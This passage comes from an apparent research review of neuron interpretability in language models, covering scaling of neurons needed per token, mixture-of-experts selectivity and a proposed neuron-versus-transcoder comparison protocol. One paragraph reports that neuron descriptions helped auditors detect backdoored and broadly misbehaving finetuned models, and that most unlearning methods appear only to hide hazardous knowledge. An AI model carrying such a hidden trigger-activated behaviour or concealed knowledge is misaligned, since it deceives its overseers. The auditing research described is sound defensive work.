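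Another objection concerns scale. To see whether neurons become sparser as models grow, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they measured how many neurons they had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every dense family, meaning models without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

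| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The results are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons, which only have to choose between two forms of a verb, while the neurons in the table have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts about the next token. Part of the increase may also come from the loss limit. Larger models usually start from a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute change.

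The study doesn't test whether individual neurons are hard to describe. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a clear explanation, someone would have to read up to 286,000 explanations to account fully for one prediction. Small sparsity percentages are therefore a poor guide to the work involved, and the number of explanations is a problem for any claim that describing neurons makes a whole model understandable. To show that learned features reduce the work, someone would also have to count how many are needed to account for one prediction.

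Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more specialised than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons seemed unusually selective when measured only on the tokens the router had sent to their expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the same tokens instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

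In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most useful if it can predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so ordinary text is the wrong place to test it. The post suggests testing on invented patterns that the model must learn on the spot, nonsense, glitch tokens, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also proposes, as a baseline, that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does.

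Shone and Dunlap provide a partial reply in the second part of their study, which compares the neurons of finetuned models with those of the original versions. Some of the finetuned models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Others had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow training. The neurons helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. They also helped to show that most of the tested methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model seem to hide it instead. Ordinary text might never reveal such behaviours. But the researchers knew that there was something to find and had the original model for comparison, and an auditor of a new model may not have these advantages.

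Some critics doubt that better descriptions of neurons address the main problem. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they have different denominators. Knowing that a neuron has one main function doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce a plan or a lie. In Shilov and colleagues' study, small groups of neurons accounted for part of the computation behind only 10.3% of predictions. Goodfire replies that its researchers describe neurons by their roles in circuits, so each description already includes some of the connections. But even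 for a task as simple as naming a capital city, Arora and colleagues picked out only 23 of the 257 neurons they traced as having especially meaningful explanations.

### A comparison on equal terms

The two sides have mostly measured different things. Paulo and colleagues tested how well one short phrase predicts a unit's activations across their whole range, and learned features are clearly easier to explain on that test. Arora and colleagues counted the units needed to reproduce a behaviour, Shone and Dunlap examined outputs, and Tigges and colleagues focused on strong activations. Their results show that neurons are much easier to explain than the scores from 2023 suggested, but not that neurons are easier to explain than learned features, which would require running both through the same tests.

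Researchers could compare the neurons in one MLP layer of a model with the features of a transcoder trained on the same layer. Each neuron's positive and negative activations would count as separate units, since a transcoder feature has only one sign. A Llama 3.1 8B layer has 28,672 of these neuron units. A dictionary of 262,000 features would need about nine times as many explanations, so the researchers should also train a transcoder with roughly as many features as there are neuron units.

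Comparing the scores is not very informative unless the neurons and transcoder features have the same coverage. To match coverage, the researchers would keep only the strongest neurons or features for each token, choosing the number so that the model's loss rises by the same amount in both cases. The transcoder's reconstruction error would count towards its rise in loss. If the loss rose by more than the chosen amount even with all the transcoder's features kept, the researchers would have to allow a larger rise for both sides or report that the transcoder can't reach that coverage. A neuron or feature would count as active on every token where it was kept, which would replace the arbitrary top 32.

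Suppose it takes 400 neurons per token, but only 60 transcoder features, to keep the rise in loss to a given level. If explanations score 0.80 on average for neurons and 0.75 for features, each neuron is easier to explain, but a reader needs almost seven times as many explanations per token. Researchers should therefore report both the average score and the number of units per token, preferably at several levels of loss. They should also sample units in proportion to how often the model uses them, because a plain average over the dictionary gives a rare feature the same weight as a common one.

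The negative passages should be equally hard for neurons and learned features. Explanations of both should be tested on random passages and on a second set, which could be passages that use the same words in other contexts or passages that activate a unit's nearest neighbour but not the unit itself. This second set may lower the scores of learned features more than those of neurons, because learned features often split one concept among several neighbours. Measuring precision on natural text would show how much the difference matters in practice.

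The same explainer should write the explanations for neurons and learned features, with the same evidence, number of attempts and word limit, and a different model should judge them. If the explainer is an agent that can run experiments on neurons, it should also be able to run them on features. If the word limit leaves room for several meanings, it should do so for both. Each explanation would have one part about what activates the unit and another about how the unit affects the output. Each part would be tested separately, so that explanations of units like the "John" neuron don't fail just because the units respond to varied inputs.

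Finally, the comparison between neurons and transcoder features needs a random control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that findings should be tested against explicit alternative hypotheses, and having the same agent explain random directions in the same layer would provide one such test. If the random directions scored nearly as well as the neurons and features, the comparison would mainly have measured how well the agent describes text.
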